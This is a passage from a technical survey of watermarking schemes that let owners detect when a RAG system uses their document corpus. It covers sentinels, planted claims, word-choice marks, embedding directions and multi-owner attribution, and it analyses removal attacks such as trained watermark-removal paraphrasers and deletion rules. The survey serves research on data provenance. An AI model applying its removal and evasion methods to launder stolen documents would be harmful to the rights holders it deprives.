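At a threshold of 0.01, at least five matches are needed. Systems with the marked corpus produced between 39 and 49. Each question must be about a different sentinel. If one of the invented names happened to appear in the data of a system that didn't use the corpus, that system could match every question about the name, and the formula would count the repeats as separate evidence.

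Four questions are usually enough. At a chance rate of 2%, the p-value for two matches out of four is

$$1-0.98^4-4(0.02)(0.98)^3\approx 0.002$$

so the owner needs only two. If a guilty system matches 90% of the time, it produces at least two matches in 99.6% of tests. Kwok and colleagues measured a detection rate above 99% with all four of their generators. The rate would probably be lower on MS MARCO, where only 78% of test questions produced a match. The same calculation gives 96% there. For RAG-WM, with its assumed chance rate of 30%, all four answers have to match, and the measured detection rate was about 85%.

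To find out who leaked a corpus, the owner can also give each customer a copy with a different set of 50 sentinels, selected from the same pool of 500 with a different key. But two random sets share five sentinels on average. If customer B leaks the corpus and the owner tests for customer A's sentinels, the shared ones alone could produce five matches roughly half the time. The owner should therefore make sure no two customers share sentinels, or compare match rates for all customers before accusing one.

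### How often ordinary users meet a sentinel

Kwok and colleagues measured interference in two ways. Retrieval interference is the share of ordinary questions for which the top five documents differ between the clean and marked corpora. Answer interference is the share for which a language model classifies the answer as changed in meaning.

With 50 sentinels in a corpus of 1,000 documents, retrieval interference was about 10%, compared with more than 80% for RAG-WM. Retrieving a sentinel doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. A sentinel in fifth place displaces only the weakest of the five documents, and the generator will usually ignore the sentinel. On the full NFCorpus, retrieval interference was 4.6% and answer interference was 1.0%.

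Interference fell as the corpus grew, but other factors matter too. FiQA has fewer documents than NFCorpus (2,944 vs. 3,633), yet its retrieval interference was only 0.1% and its answer interference was zero. The difference may come from sentinels like the trial of agent Q, which read much like the genuine medical studies in NFCorpus. An owner with a small corpus would benefit from testing typical user questions before publishing and replacing any sentinel that appears in the results.

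### Marking the reasoning instead of the answer

RAG©, the scheme by Guo and colleagues, marks the reasoning. For each test question, a language model writes two different lines of reasoning that reach the same correct answer. If the question is when a two-year warranty bought in March 2024 expires, the first might add two to the year and the second might count forward 24 months, both giving March 2026. The owner adds both to the corpus and makes the second one the target.

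The owner also writes a short phrase and adds it to both the target reasoning and the test question. The retriever should return the target when the question includes the phrase, but not otherwise. To achieve this, the owner looks for a phrase that moves the question as far as possible from its usual neighbours:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\left\lVert E(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d\in N_k(x)}E(d)\right\rVert$$

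Here x is the question, δ is the phrase, E gives a text's vector, and N_k is the set of k documents closest to x alone. A separate limit keeps the wording natural. This method searches for text far from the centre of a group of documents, whereas corpus poisoning searches for text near the centre of a group of questions. The target document also contains the phrase, so it should be one of the few still close to the question once the phrase is added.

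One version of the scheme searches for the phrase with a publicly available retriever. The other asks GPT-4 for a phrase that contains rare words, which takes fewer resources. In both versions, a language model also rewrites the target reasoning to make it less similar to the plain question. Without this step, the plain question retrieved the target much more often.

To test a suspect system, the owner asks 100 questions with and without the phrase. GPT-4 judges whether each answer follows the target reasoning, scoring 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The owner then checks whether the scores differ using a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired results without assuming a bell curve. The paper's null hypothesis is that the two scores add up to zero, but a perfectly working mark would also produce that sum, with scores of 1 and −1. Guo and colleagues presumably meant that the difference between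 the scores is zero.

Averaged over the four generators, the version that searches with a retriever produced the target reasoning for 88 to 89% of questions on the three datasets. The version that takes less compute did so for 76 to 83%. The p-values were 10⁻⁶ or lower for systems with the marked corpus and 1.00 for systems without it.

Across all generators and both versions, the final answer was wrong for 9 to 22% of test questions, compared with 78 to 93% for three poisoning and backdoor attacks used as marks. This comparison favors RAG©, because those attacks count as successful only when the answer is wrong. Some of RAG©'s errors might also have occurred without a mark. These error rates are a poor measure of harm to ordinary users, since only the owner is likely to ask the questions with the phrase. Guo and colleagues don't compare RAG© with RAG-WM or SentinelRAG.

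The scheme works only if the suspect system shows its reasoning. A system that replied only "March 2026" would be correct but would give the owner no evidence.

### Adding claims that are meant to be true

Yang and colleagues try to avoid planting any false claims. Their scheme, KMW, uses the mark to fill gaps in the corpus. A language model extracts entities and relations from about 2,000 passages and predicts further relations that the text implies but doesn't state. If the documents state that a pump uses a certain seal and that the seal withstands salt water, the model might predict that the pump is suitable for ships. A language model then writes a passage about each prediction, and the owner merges it into the prediction's source document.

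Because the claim is true, an innocent system could also make it, so it can't serve as evidence. KMW therefore puts the mark back in the wording. The wording encodes a 24-bit message, which could contain copyright details, rather than only showing that a mark is present. At each token, a keyed hash selects one bit of the message and splits the vocabulary into a list for 1 and a list for 0. The model then favors tokens from the list that matches the bit.

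Suppose the tokens on the list for 1 have a total probability of 0.4. The scheme might raise this to 0.6 to write a 1 and lower it to 0.2 to write a 0. If ones and zeros are equally common, the average is still 0.4. This is why Yang and colleagues call the method unbiased and expect it to preserve the quality of the text.

To read the message, the owner asks the suspect system about the planted passages and counts each token in the answers as a vote for a 1 or a 0. Yang and colleagues recovered all 24 bits on every dataset and with all three generators. If an innocent system's answers amount to random bits, it should match the whole message about once in 17 million tests. But the owner needed about 1,800 questions, three for each of 600 planted passages, and a suspect might notice that many. A version that shows only whether a mark is present uses 200 passages and needs fewer questions than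 Ward or RAG-WM.

The paper measures harm with a "Knowledge Correct Rate", based on Gemini's judgment of whether the planted passages are factually correct. It reports a 1.2% negative effect on the system's main task. A predicted relation can still be wrong. For example, a pump's seal may withstand salt water while its casing rusts. A language model acting as judge could miss the same problem as the model that made the prediction. Such an error might also do more harm than an absurd one, because a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

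### Marks in pictures

Some RAG systems retrieve images and answer with a model that can read them. *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* (Chen, Lou and Wang, 2025) proposes a scheme called AQUA for these systems. The owner adds two kinds of artificial images to the corpus. One kind contains an invented acronym and its meaning, such as UGP for "Unicorn Grammar Parser", and the owner later asks what UGP stands for. The other kind shows an unlikely scene, such as a dog reading a book with a red apple on its head, and the owner asks which fruit is on the dog's head.

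The scene has an advantage over a planted sentence because a picture of a dog with an apple on its head makes no claim about real dogs. But a system without the images could easily guess "apple" too, so AQUA compares the suspect system's success rate with that of a system known not to have them. The acronyms gave much stronger results, with p-values below 10⁻¹²⁷ in every test, compared with about 10⁻²⁶ for the weakest scene result.

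The researchers added 50 marked images to each of two collections, one with 58,075 images and one with 389,749, and asked ten differently worded questions about each marked image. When the retriever returned the right image, the four generators gave the expected answer to 75 to almost 100% of the acronym questions and 68 to 98% of the scene questions. Both kinds of mark were detectable at the 0.05 level within 30 questions, while a more traditional image watermark, which hides the signal in tiny changes to the pixels, needed over 200. The p-values probably exaggerate the evidence, because ten answers about the same image aren't independent.

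When the collection held a single marked image, the retriever did not return it for any of more than 10,000 ordinary questions. Even after the researchers added 10,000 marked images to the smaller collection, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary questions retrieved one. But a marked image of a monkey holding a piece of fruit like a phone ranked about third on average for related questions, such as "What is the monkey holding?" A language model rated the answers to these questions as 76% similar to those of a system without the mark. Chen and colleagues consider this harmless, but the image may have changed some answers. The acronyms are less likely to affect other users' answers, since only the owner is likely to ask about UGP.

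### A claim and a word pattern together

The schemes so far rely on either content or wording for evidence. *Who Stole Your Data?* uses both, as mentioned earlier, and accuses a system if either test is positive. For the content, the owner chooses facts from a large pool that resemble those in the document but don't match them:

$$\tau_{\text{sim}}<\text{similarity}(f,g)<\tau_{\text{ident}}$$

Here f is a fact in the document, g is a candidate from the pool, and the two thresholds exclude candidates that are unrelated to f or nearly identical to it. A language model scores each candidate on how well it fits the document and how distinctive it is, then writes the highest-scoring ones into the text. The pool's facts may be true in their original context, but the owner invents their connection to this document.

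The table shows where each layer's score settled as the number of answers grew, for a system with access to marked documents and one without.

| Layer | Measure | With marked documents | Without marked documents | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added facts | Share of questions answered | 88% | 53% | 86 to 88% |
| Green tokens | z-score | 6.23 | 0.78 | 3.48 |

The researchers meant the questions to be unanswerable without the added facts, but the system without them still answered more than half. The fact test therefore has a much higher chance rate than SentinelRAG's 2%, and the guilty system barely passed its threshold. That threshold may be too strict. If the chance rate is 53% and the owner asks 100 questions at the paper's stated significance level of 0.005, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 66%, which the guilty system would pass easily.

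The green-token results show a wider gap, though the description of the test is inconsistent. The set-up puts 25% of the vocabulary on the green list, but the formula uses 50%. That mismatch would give innocent systems strongly negative scores, so their score of 0.78 suggests that the researchers actually used matching values.

According to the paper, combining the layers produces fewer false positives and false negatives than using one alone. It should reduce false negatives, since a system escapes only if both tests miss it. But if a positive result on either test counts, an innocent system has two chances to be flagged, which can roughly double the false positive rate unless the owner makes each threshold stricter, as with WARDEN's several p-values. Both layers also fail if the retriever doesn't return the marked document.

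## Can a mark show whose document was used when many owners share one index?

Suppose the pump manufacturer, a distributor and a trade magazine all license their documents to the same RAG operator, which puts them in one searchable index. The operator owes each owner a fee whenever an answer uses that owner's text. The manufacturer suspects that the operator pays for only some of these answers. Both sides agree that the documents are in the index, so the manufacturer has to show which answers used them.

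### One answer, several owners

Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a pump used in seawater. The retriever returns the manufacturer's terms, the distributor's leaflet and a magazine review, and the generator combines them into a two-sentence answer. If only a third of the wording comes from the manufacturer, any mark in its documents will be faint in the answer.

Sentinels avoid this blending because no other owner's documents mention Xylophine-9. But even if each recipient gets its own set of sentinels, as Kwok and colleagues propose, a sentinel shows only that the corpus is in the index, not that the operator used the warranty terms to answer a customer.

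The test must also not give a positive result for any owner whose documents were not used. Designers usually check for false positives on systems with no marked documents, but a shared index that lacks one owner's documents can still contain many other owners' marks. More owners also create more chances for a false positive, as with WARDEN's several p-values. If 200 owners each run an independent test with a 1% false positive rate on a system that uses none of their documents, there is an 87% chance of at least one false positive. A stricter threshold would lower that chance, but each owner would then need stronger evidence.

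Attribution is much simpler when the operator cooperates. In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (2023), which deals with training data, the platform gives each data provider a mark of ten invisible characters. It inserts the mark in the provider's most distinctive sentences and trains the model to reproduce the mark when it generates text based on those sentences. Shorter marks made attribution more accurate but allowed fewer distinct marks. An operator who wanted to avoid paying could leave the characters out.

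### Leaning towards a secret direction

DirBucket, the method in *Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026), is meant for cases where the operator doesn't cooperate. Each owner paraphrases their documents so that the meaning stays the same but the embeddings shift slightly towards secret directions. The paper's term for these, "provider-bucket" directions, suggests that each owner sorts documents into buckets and uses a different direction for each bucket. An auditor then looks for the shift in the operator's written answers.

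Marks in purchased embeddings disappear when a thief re-embeds the text with another model. DirBucket's lean comes from the text itself, so the auditor can test for it by embedding the answers with the owner's model, whichever retriever the operator uses.

In the pump example, each vector now gets two more entries. The third measures its lean along the manufacturer's secret direction, and the fourth its lean along the distributor's. The warranty terms start at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The manufacturer generates many paraphrases of them and keeps one at about (0.597, 0.796, 0.1, 0). Similarity to the question about warranty length falls only from 0.960 to 0.955, so the retriever should still return the paraphrase.

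The answers lean less than the document, because the generator rewords it and mixes in other passages. Suppose their average lean along the manufacturer's direction is μ = 0.03, while unrelated answers vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ = 0.05. A single answer then proves nothing. Over n answers the random variation partly cancels out but the lean doesn't, so the expected z-score is

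$$z=\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

The expected z-score is 0.6 for one answer, 3 for 25 answers and 6 for 100. Along the distributor's direction, it stays at zero however many answers the auditor collects. However, blending in other owners' text increases the number of answers needed. If it halved the lean to 0.015, the auditor would need 100 answers instead of 25 to reach a z-score of 3.

The secret directions don't have to be exactly at right angles. Two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the distributor's test would pick up only about 2% of the manufacturer's lean.

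A bigger problem is that answers on some subjects can lean towards the distributor's direction without the mark. If every answer about warranties leaned that way by 0.02, 100 of them would give a z-score of 4 even if the index held none of the distributor's documents. Collecting more answers would make this false positive worse. The auditor could correct for it by measuring the lean of unmarked answers to the same questions and subtracting it.

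### What DirBucket detected

The main benchmark mixes text from several owners and allows the auditor only black-box access. DirBucket detected the operator's misuse in every audit within 23 answers and never gave a positive result for an owner who wasn't the target. No other method that Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues compared did both consistently. Detection worked equally well on a second benchmark built from real clinical, legal and cyber-threat-intelligence collections.

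The abstract leaves out the number of owners and audits, the test statistic, the false positive rate, and the names of the generators and rival methods. The number of audits matters most for the claim about other owners. As with Ward's error-free tests, a small number of audits couldn't rule out a false positive rate of several percent, which would be far too high for a marketplace with hundreds of owners.

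The mark also remained detectable after "adversarial post-answer laundering", in which the operator rewrites each answer before the user sees it. No evasion strategy defeated detection while preserving the answer quality that users perceive, but some may have defeated it by making answers worse. The abstract doesn't list the strategies or give the size of any loss in quality, and an operator facing large fees might accept slightly worse answers.

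Like Ward, DirBucket requires the owner to publish paraphrases, which makes it a poor fit for contracts or dosing instructions.

### A message spread over many passages

KMW, the scheme by Yang and colleagues that plants passages meant to be true, could identify an owner directly. In the tests, its 24-bit message was "ACL", at eight bits per letter. KMW splits the message into six four-bit segments and puts one in each planted passage. With 600 passages, each segment appears about 100 times.

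The owner then needs questions that retrieve these passages. A language model writes up to three questions about each passage, phrased so that a good answer will reuse the passage's words. A simulated RAG system checks whether each question retrieves the right passage, and the results guide further attempts. When the suspect system used Contriever instead of the simulator's retriever, it retrieved only 76% of the planted passages, but the owner could still read the message.

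The reliability of the vote on each bit depends on how much text the owner collects. If the owner plants N passages and asks q questions to recover b bits, each bit appears in N/b passages and each passage gets q/N questions. The evidence for each bit is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{N}{b}\times\frac{q}{N}=\frac{q}{b}$$

N cancels out, so planting more passages shouldn't help unless the owner also asks more questions. The experimental results are consistent with this. The main tests used about 1,800 questions, but the owner could recover all 24 bits with 500 and more than 90% of them with 200. With a 32-bit message and 100 questions, the owner recovered 75% of the bits.

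A test with the wrong key, or on an unmarked system, matches about half the bits, as random guessing would. This should also limit confusion between owners. The word lists depend on the owner's key and on the fact behind each question, so text from another owner's passage adds random votes instead of votes for a rival message. If 60% of the tokens from the right passage vote correctly and half of each answer comes from elsewhere, 55% of all votes are still correct, but the owner needs about four times as many votes for the same confidence, as in the DirBucket example.

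Yang and colleagues marked one owner's corpus at a time, so they haven't directly tested an index shared by several owners. In their closest test, they added unmarked text equal to 20 to 100% of the corpus, and the owner still recovered 99 to 100% of the bits. Retrieving up to 20 passages per question didn't reduce recovery either. A shared index would be harder if several owners had documents on the same subject, because a question could retrieve one owner's documents instead of another's.

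### How errors affect attribution

Yang and colleagues also tested changes a thief might make to the corpus or the system. When the thief kept a random 20% of the corpus, the owner recovered more than 80% of the bits. Having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the retrieved passages lowered recovery by 5 to 10%. That loss is surprisingly small for a mark in the wording, since paraphrasing removed both Ward's mark and the canaries' mark in Kwok and colleagues' tests.

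Replacing words with synonyms had almost no effect. The large number of votes seems to explain this better than the step Yang and colleagues credit, which groups synonyms before dividing the vocabulary. Their published procedure puts half of each group on each list, so swapping in a synonym should change the vote about half the time.

Filters didn't remove many of KMW's passages either. A perplexity filter caught 0.18% of them, compared with 91% of RAG-WM's. A filter for duplicate content removed at most 6.2% on any of the four datasets.

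Two changes that an operator might well make for ordinary reasons did more damage. Summarising the top three passages before they reached the generator cut recovery to 83%, and a system prompt that required a friendly tone and at least one analogy cut it to 66%.

A recovery rate of 66% is above the 50% expected by chance, but when many owners share an index, the message also has to differ clearly from every other owner's. The table converts the published recovery rates to whole bits and gives the chance that another owner's random message would fit at least as well.

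| Change to the system | Message length | Bits correct | Chance that a random message fits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 1 in 17 million |
| Passages summarised | 24 | 20 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Friendly style with an analogy | 24 | 16 | 1 in 13 |
| Passages summarised | 16 | 15 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Friendly style with an analogy | 16 | 14 | 1 in 480 |

With a 24-bit message and 100 other owners, on average seven or eight would fit the friendly-style answers as well as the true owner does. The 16-bit version separates owners better under both changes because it puts only one bit in each passage, which makes each bit easier to read. It allows only 65,536 possible messages, but that is enough for most marketplaces.

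A longer message distinguishes owners better if the error rate doesn't rise. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) tests 64-bit marks on AI-written text with 10 to 100,000 users, and counts a match when at least 85% of the bits agree. A random message passes that threshold about once in 560 million tries, so a chance match is unlikely even with 100,000 users. But the marks in that paper were almost never detected after paraphrasing unless the designers had trained the system to withstand it. At KMW's rate of 500 questions for 24 bits, 64 bits would take more than 1,300 questions. Error correction like RShield's could also help, by making the owners' messages differ in many bits.

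### Looking at the retrieved passages

Blending happens in the generator, so an auditor who can see the passages before they reach it has an easier job. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the team behind ESpeW) designed the mark in *SARW* for this kind of check. They turn a copyright statement into a graph of linked facts and break it into small, separately verifiable pieces called semantic atoms. For the pump manufacturer, these might be its name, the year and the licence terms.

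SARW hides each atom in a document on a related topic, using wording that looks ordinary. It also adjusts the documents so that the retriever is likely to return them. Detection accuracy was above 90% in most configurations, on both general and specialised questions. According to the abstract, the mark resists paraphrasing, corpus tampering and partial retrieval, but the abstract has no separate figures for these attacks.

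An auditor who sees the retrieved passages can check each one separately, so the distributor's text can't dilute the manufacturer's mark. But an auditor with black-box access usually sees only the answer. SARW would suit a marketplace whose contracts require the operator to log retrieved passages, or a lawsuit in which a court orders the operator to hand them over. A system that shows users the full text of its sources might also reveal enough, but an operator who wants to avoid fees has little reason to show that text and could leave some sources out.

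### Two owners with nearly the same text

Suppose the distributor's catalogue repeats the warranty terms and each company publishes its own marked paraphrase. If the retriever returns both, each mark reaches the answer at roughly half strength. Both tests can eventually give a positive result, and both results are correct.

With k = 1, the retriever returns only the closer version. If the manufacturer's paraphrase has a similarity of 0.955 to the warranty question and the distributor's has 0.957, the retriever always returns the distributor's. The manufacturer's test then finds nothing, even though its document is in the index. This is the right result for a fee based on use, because the operator never used the manufacturer's copy, but it is a false negative if the manufacturer is trying to prove theft. An operator who deletes near-duplicates before building the index chooses one version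 for all questions.

A marking scheme can itself determine who gets paid in such cases. A paraphrase that makes a document even slightly less similar to common questions could cost its owner most of the fees for that subject.

Jovanović and colleagues tested Ward on overlapping articles, but only one owner's articles carried a mark, so the results don't show whether Ward could distinguish between two owners who each marked their own version.

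### Marked text that someone else copies

The magazine might copy the manufacturer's marked terms into a review and license the review to the operator. The manufacturer's test could then be positive even though the operator never received the manufacturer's documents. The test would correctly trace the text to the manufacturer but wrongly indicate that the manufacturer supplied it. Giving each licensee a differently marked copy would help, because the mark would then identify the magazine's copy.

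If the magazine rewrites the text to add its own mark, the rewrite may damage the manufacturer's mark. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) describes this problem for marks based on word choice. Each mark makes some words more common, and a second mark shifts the word frequencies again, so the first mark's detector may no longer find its pattern. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a strong mark can hide a weak one and that some people may overwrite marks deliberately. *Waterfall* (2024), whose scheme also marks documents by paraphrasing them, includes overwriting with the same scheme among the attacks it considers.

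The 2024 survey suggests putting different marks in different parts of a document, such as the title, abstract and main text. Owners would have to agree on who uses which part, and a RAG system that splits documents into chunks might retrieve only one chunk.

DirBucket's marks could coexist in principle, since a vector can lean in two directions at once. A document with the vector (0.594, 0.792, 0.1, 0.1) would carry both the manufacturer's mark and the distributor's. But the manufacturer's mark depends on particular wording, which the distributor's paraphrase might not preserve.

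The generator may also add a mark. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, reports that Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models will watermark their text through small changes in word choice. This mark shouldn't favor one owner over another, because its pattern doesn't depend on whose passage the model read. But each time it changes a word the generator would otherwise have copied, it removes some evidence for an owner whose mark is in the wording. A mark that relies on a lean in meaning should be weakened less, if the new words mean much the same.

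## Can a RAG operator remove the mark from stolen documents?

An operator who has stolen a corpus can reword its passages, delete some documents, add others, or tell the generator to ignore anything doubtful. All of these can also damage the corpus. Evaluating a removal attack therefore requires measuring both how much of the mark remains and how many documents or answers the operator loses.

Kwok and colleagues ran the widest set of removal tests. They attacked their own scheme, SentinelRAG, in eight ways, and included rival schemes in some of the tests. Each corpus held 50 sentinels, and the owner needed at least five matches to accuse anyone.

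### Rewording the retrieved passages

The simplest attack rewords each retrieved passage before it reaches the generator, without changing the corpus. Kwok and colleagues paraphrased the passages with an 8-billion-parameter language model and, in a separate test, used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese and back. The table shows results before the attack, after paraphrasing and after translation. Results are z-scores for Ward and the canaries of Liu and colleagues, which mark the wording, and the number of matches in 50 questions for the two schemes that plant claims.

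| Scheme | NFCorpus | FiQA | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 3.40 / −0.44 / 0.46 | 3.99 / −0.27 / 0.81 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Canaries | 2.84 / 0.81 / 1.47 | 5.93 / −0.51 / 2.50 | 0.85 / −0.48 / 0.52 | 2.46 / 0.33 / 1.50 |
| RAG-WM | 45 / 44 / 44 | 50 / 50 / 45 | 48 / 48 / 43 | 50 / 45 / 39 |
| SentinelRAG | 47 / 45 / 45 | 49 / 47 / 45 | 39 / 26 / 28 | 46 / 35 / 33 |

Both attacks brought Ward's z-score close to zero. The canaries remained detectable at the 0.01 level only on FiQA after translation, and on MS MARCO they weren't detectable even before the attack. The planted claims mostly survived. SentinelRAG lost a third of its matches on MS MARCO, but the 26 that remained were still far more than five.

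Lv and colleagues found larger losses in their own test of RAG-WM. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the passages, the number of matches in 30 questions fell from 24 to 17 on NFCorpus, from 18 to 13 on TREC-COVID and from 19 to 12 on MS MARCO. They capped each paraphrase at 200 tokens, which may have cut off some marks, since RAG-WM attaches its marks to existing passages. When they instead asked GPT-3.5 to delete unrelated sentences, 14, 12 and 10 matches remained on the same datasets. All of these counts are above the three matches that Lv and colleagues require.

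Rewording adds a step for the operator on every question. Kwok and colleagues don't measure how it affects ordinary answers, though a careless paraphrase could change a dose or a part number.

### Why Ward started so low

Ward's scores before the attack, 3.40 and 3.99, were below its designers' threshold of 4, so by that standard the owner would have missed the theft even without any rewording. In the tests by Jovanović and colleagues, the lowest score for a system using the marked articles was 6.0, and several were above 20.

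The watermark settings can't explain the gap, because Kwok and colleagues copied them from the original paper. They also rewrote the whole corpus, so all five retrieved passages carried the mark, whereas often only one in three did in the original tests. The higher share of marked passages should have made the signal stronger.

The other differences worked against Ward. Jovanović and colleagues asked 200 questions about articles of 500 to 1,000 words, and their main tests simulated a retriever that never missed. Kwok and colleagues used a real retriever and, on NFCorpus, much shorter medical abstracts. Their default generator, GPT-5-mini, is also newer and may copy less wording. They don't state how many questions they asked, and this matters because the z-score grows with the square root of the amount of text. If 200 questions give a score of 6.0, then n questions give about

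$$z\approx 6.0\sqrt{\frac{n}{200}}$$

This equals 3.4 at 64 questions, so a shorter test could explain the whole gap for the weakest of the original systems. A shorter test is unlikely to explain the whole gap for a system that scored 20.8, because the test would have had to be only about five questions long.

The low starting score also makes it harder to tell whether rewording removed all of the mark or only most of it. If a fifth of the signal had survived on NFCorpus, the expected score would be about 0.7. Chance alone moves a z-score by about 1 in either direction, so a result of −0.44 would not be surprising. But if a fifth of a score of 20.8 survived, the result would be about 4.2, which would still pass Ward's threshold. So the retest shows that rewording defeats a weak Ward signal, but a longer test would be needed to show that it defeats a strong one.

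### Paraphrasers built to remove watermarks

An operator can train a small language model to remove watermarks instead of relying on a general-purpose paraphraser. *RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack. The attacker needs about 100 marked texts, each paired with the question it answers, but doesn't need the key or the detector.

During training, the model writes several paraphrases of each text. Training rewards it for keeping the meaning and for choosing words to which an ordinary model gives high probability given only the question, and penalizes it for words that are likely only given the marked text. Training took 30 to 90 minutes on four GPUs.

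Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector no longer flags the text and its meaning stays close to the original. They tested 1,500-token texts marked with a single fixed green list, the kind of mark the canaries use. A 3-billion-parameter model trained for the attack succeeded on 98.5% of them, and GPT-4o, told only to paraphrase, on 6.75%. On five other watermarks at the same length, the trained model's success rate was 67 to 78% and GPT-4o's was 10 to 62%.

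Ordinary paraphrasing works less well on long texts because a small surplus of green tokens is easier to detect as the text grows. GPT-4o's success rate against the fixed green list was 50% at 500 tokens. Telling a model to reason before rewriting helped in many cases. With another watermark, it raised one 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 500-token texts from 39% to 76%.

*The Mark Fades* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no training. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidate paraphrases and keeps those that best balance removing the mark with preserving the meaning. The attack uses a language model's estimates of how likely each word is to help find the words that carry the mark. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against several watermarks, using models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

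Neither paper tests a RAG system. Someone who steals a corpus marked with Ward has plenty of text for training a removal attack, because every rewritten document is marked. With canaries, the thief has perhaps a dozen marked documents among thousands and doesn't know which they are.

The reported success rates may also overstate the threat to Ward, because they apply to one text at a time. A text with a z-score of 1 passes as unmarked, but 100 such texts pooled would have a score of about 10. Ward pools answers, so an attack has to remove nearly all the surplus from each one. Both attacks also try to preserve meaning, so neither should remove a planted claim.

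### Deleting documents that look planted

To remove claims, the operator has to find the documents that contain them. Ordinary users rarely have a reason to look for a sentinel, and Kwok and colleagues tested three deletion rules based on this.

For the retrieval-frequency rule, the operator runs a large set of ordinary questions and deletes every document that never reaches the top k. For the embedding-distance rule, they delete any document whose vector is too far from those of all the documents the questions retrieved. For the entity-graph rule, they link names that appear in the same document and delete documents whose names have no close link to names in the retrieved documents. The table gives the share of genuine documents lost and how many of the 50 sentinels remain.

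| Documents deleted | NFCorpus | FiQA | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the top 10 | 17.5% / 48 | 48.0% / 4 | 79.2% / 1 | 92.7% / 2 |
| Never in the top 100 | 0.02% / 50 | 12.2% / 26 | 37.1% / 20 | 67.7% / 11 |
| Embedding distance above 0.5 | 5.4% / 46 | 36.7% / 3 | 3.7% / 49 | 5.8% / 47 |
| Embedding distance above 0.7 | 0% / 50 | 0.03% / 49 | 0% / 50 | 0% / 50 |
| Weak links in the entity graph | 0.2% / 49 | 1.8% / 41 | 7.9% / 12 | 3.6% / 15 |

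Of the successful removals, the embedding-distance rule on FiQA deleted the smallest share of genuine documents, 36.7%, and left three sentinels. FiQA is a small corpus about a single field, so its genuine documents sit close together and the sentinels are easier to separate from them. The frequency rule worked on three corpora, but only by deleting about half of FiQA and most of the other two.

Kwok and colleagues measure the share of documents lost rather than how many answers get worse, and that share probably overstates the damage to users. The operator ran about 510,000 questions on MS MARCO, and the deleted documents had not reached the top ten for any of them. A thief who cares mainly about common questions might accept losing documents that are rarely retrieved, and would have a smaller index to run. But a real thief may not have half a million realistic questions to run.

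The sentinel counts are also slightly generous to the owner, because a sentinel that survives must still produce a match. On HotpotQA, the strictest embedding-distance rule left exactly five. At that corpus's normal match rate of 92%, the chance that all five match is

$$0.92^5\approx 0.66$$

Looking for unusual documents worked poorly. Kwok and colleagues tried three outlier detectors on the embeddings and a perplexity filter on the text. When they set each to flag 5% of genuine documents, none caught more than 14% of the sentinels. On NFCorpus, one detector rated the sentinels as more normal than the genuine documents.

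Evidence conflicts on whether perplexity can expose RAG-WM's marked texts. Lv and colleagues sorted 2,000 clean and 200 marked texts into two clusters by perplexity and treated the smaller cluster as marked. The F1 scores, which combine missed marks and false alarms, were only 7 to 16%. But when Yang and colleagues tested KMW, a perplexity filter caught 91% of RAG-WM's passages.

Lv and colleagues also tested a duplicate filter, which removed nothing. It compared hashes, so it could catch only exact copies. A filter like CleanBase, which looks for groups of similar documents, would be a harder test because RAG-WM writes four or five texts for each claim.

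RAG-WM resists the deletion of poorly connected entities because it builds its claims from names common in the corpus. Lv and colleagues kept only the 20% most connected entities in NFCorpus and their relations. The system then gave the same answer as before to only 25% of ordinary questions, but 22 of the 30 test questions still produced a match. SentinelRAG's invented names interfere less with ordinary questions but are easier to isolate. On MS MARCO, the entity-graph rule deleted 38 of the 50 sentinels.

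### A lower limit on the loss

Kwok and colleagues prove that any deletion rule must delete a minimum share of the genuine documents. This minimum depends on how different the sentinels look from genuine documents, measured by the total variation distance δ. For a feature such as embedding distance, δ is the largest difference that any deletion rule based on that feature can achieve between the share of sentinels it deletes and the share of genuine documents it deletes. It is 0 if the two groups look identical and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

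The proof has three steps, for an owner who planted m sentinels and needs τ of them:

1. To escape, the operator must leave at most τ − 1 sentinels, so they must delete at least m − τ + 1.
2. The share of sentinels deleted is therefore at least (m − τ + 1)/m.
3. The share of genuine documents deleted can be smaller than this by at most δ.

If L is the share of genuine documents lost, then

$$L\ge\frac{m-\tau+1}{m}-\delta$$

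With 50 sentinels and five needed, the operator must delete at least 46, or 92%. The largest distance that Kwok and colleagues report is 0.606, for embedding distance on FiQA. This gives

$$L\ge 0.92-0.606=0.314$$

so the operator must lose at least 31.4% of the genuine documents. The rule that worked on FiQA lost 36.7%, which is close to the limit.

An operator who indexes a random part of the corpus isn't using any feature, so δ is 0 and they must expect to give up about 92% of it. Chance can make the outcome better or worse. If the operator keeps a share ρ of the documents, the expected number of sentinels is λ = 50ρ, and the probability of keeping at least five is approximately

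$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{4}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

The owner's chance of detecting the stolen documents is 97% when the operator keeps a fifth of the corpus, 56% for a tenth and 11% for a twentieth. In the experiments, the owner could still detect a random tenth on three of the four corpora, but this was partly luck, as HotpotQA gave 11 matches when five were expected. On MS MARCO, where fewer sentinels produce a match to begin with, the owner failed even when the operator kept a fifth.

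RAG-WM did worse in this test, partly because of how Kwok and colleagues scored it. They assumed that innocent systems match 30% of RAG-WM's claims, a figure based on FiQA, so 19 matches out of 50 on HotpotQA, with half the corpus present, did not count as a detection. But the highest rate of chance matches they measured on HotpotQA was 1.5%. At that rate, even the four matches found with a fifth of the corpus present would give a p-value of about 0.007.

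### What the limit leaves out

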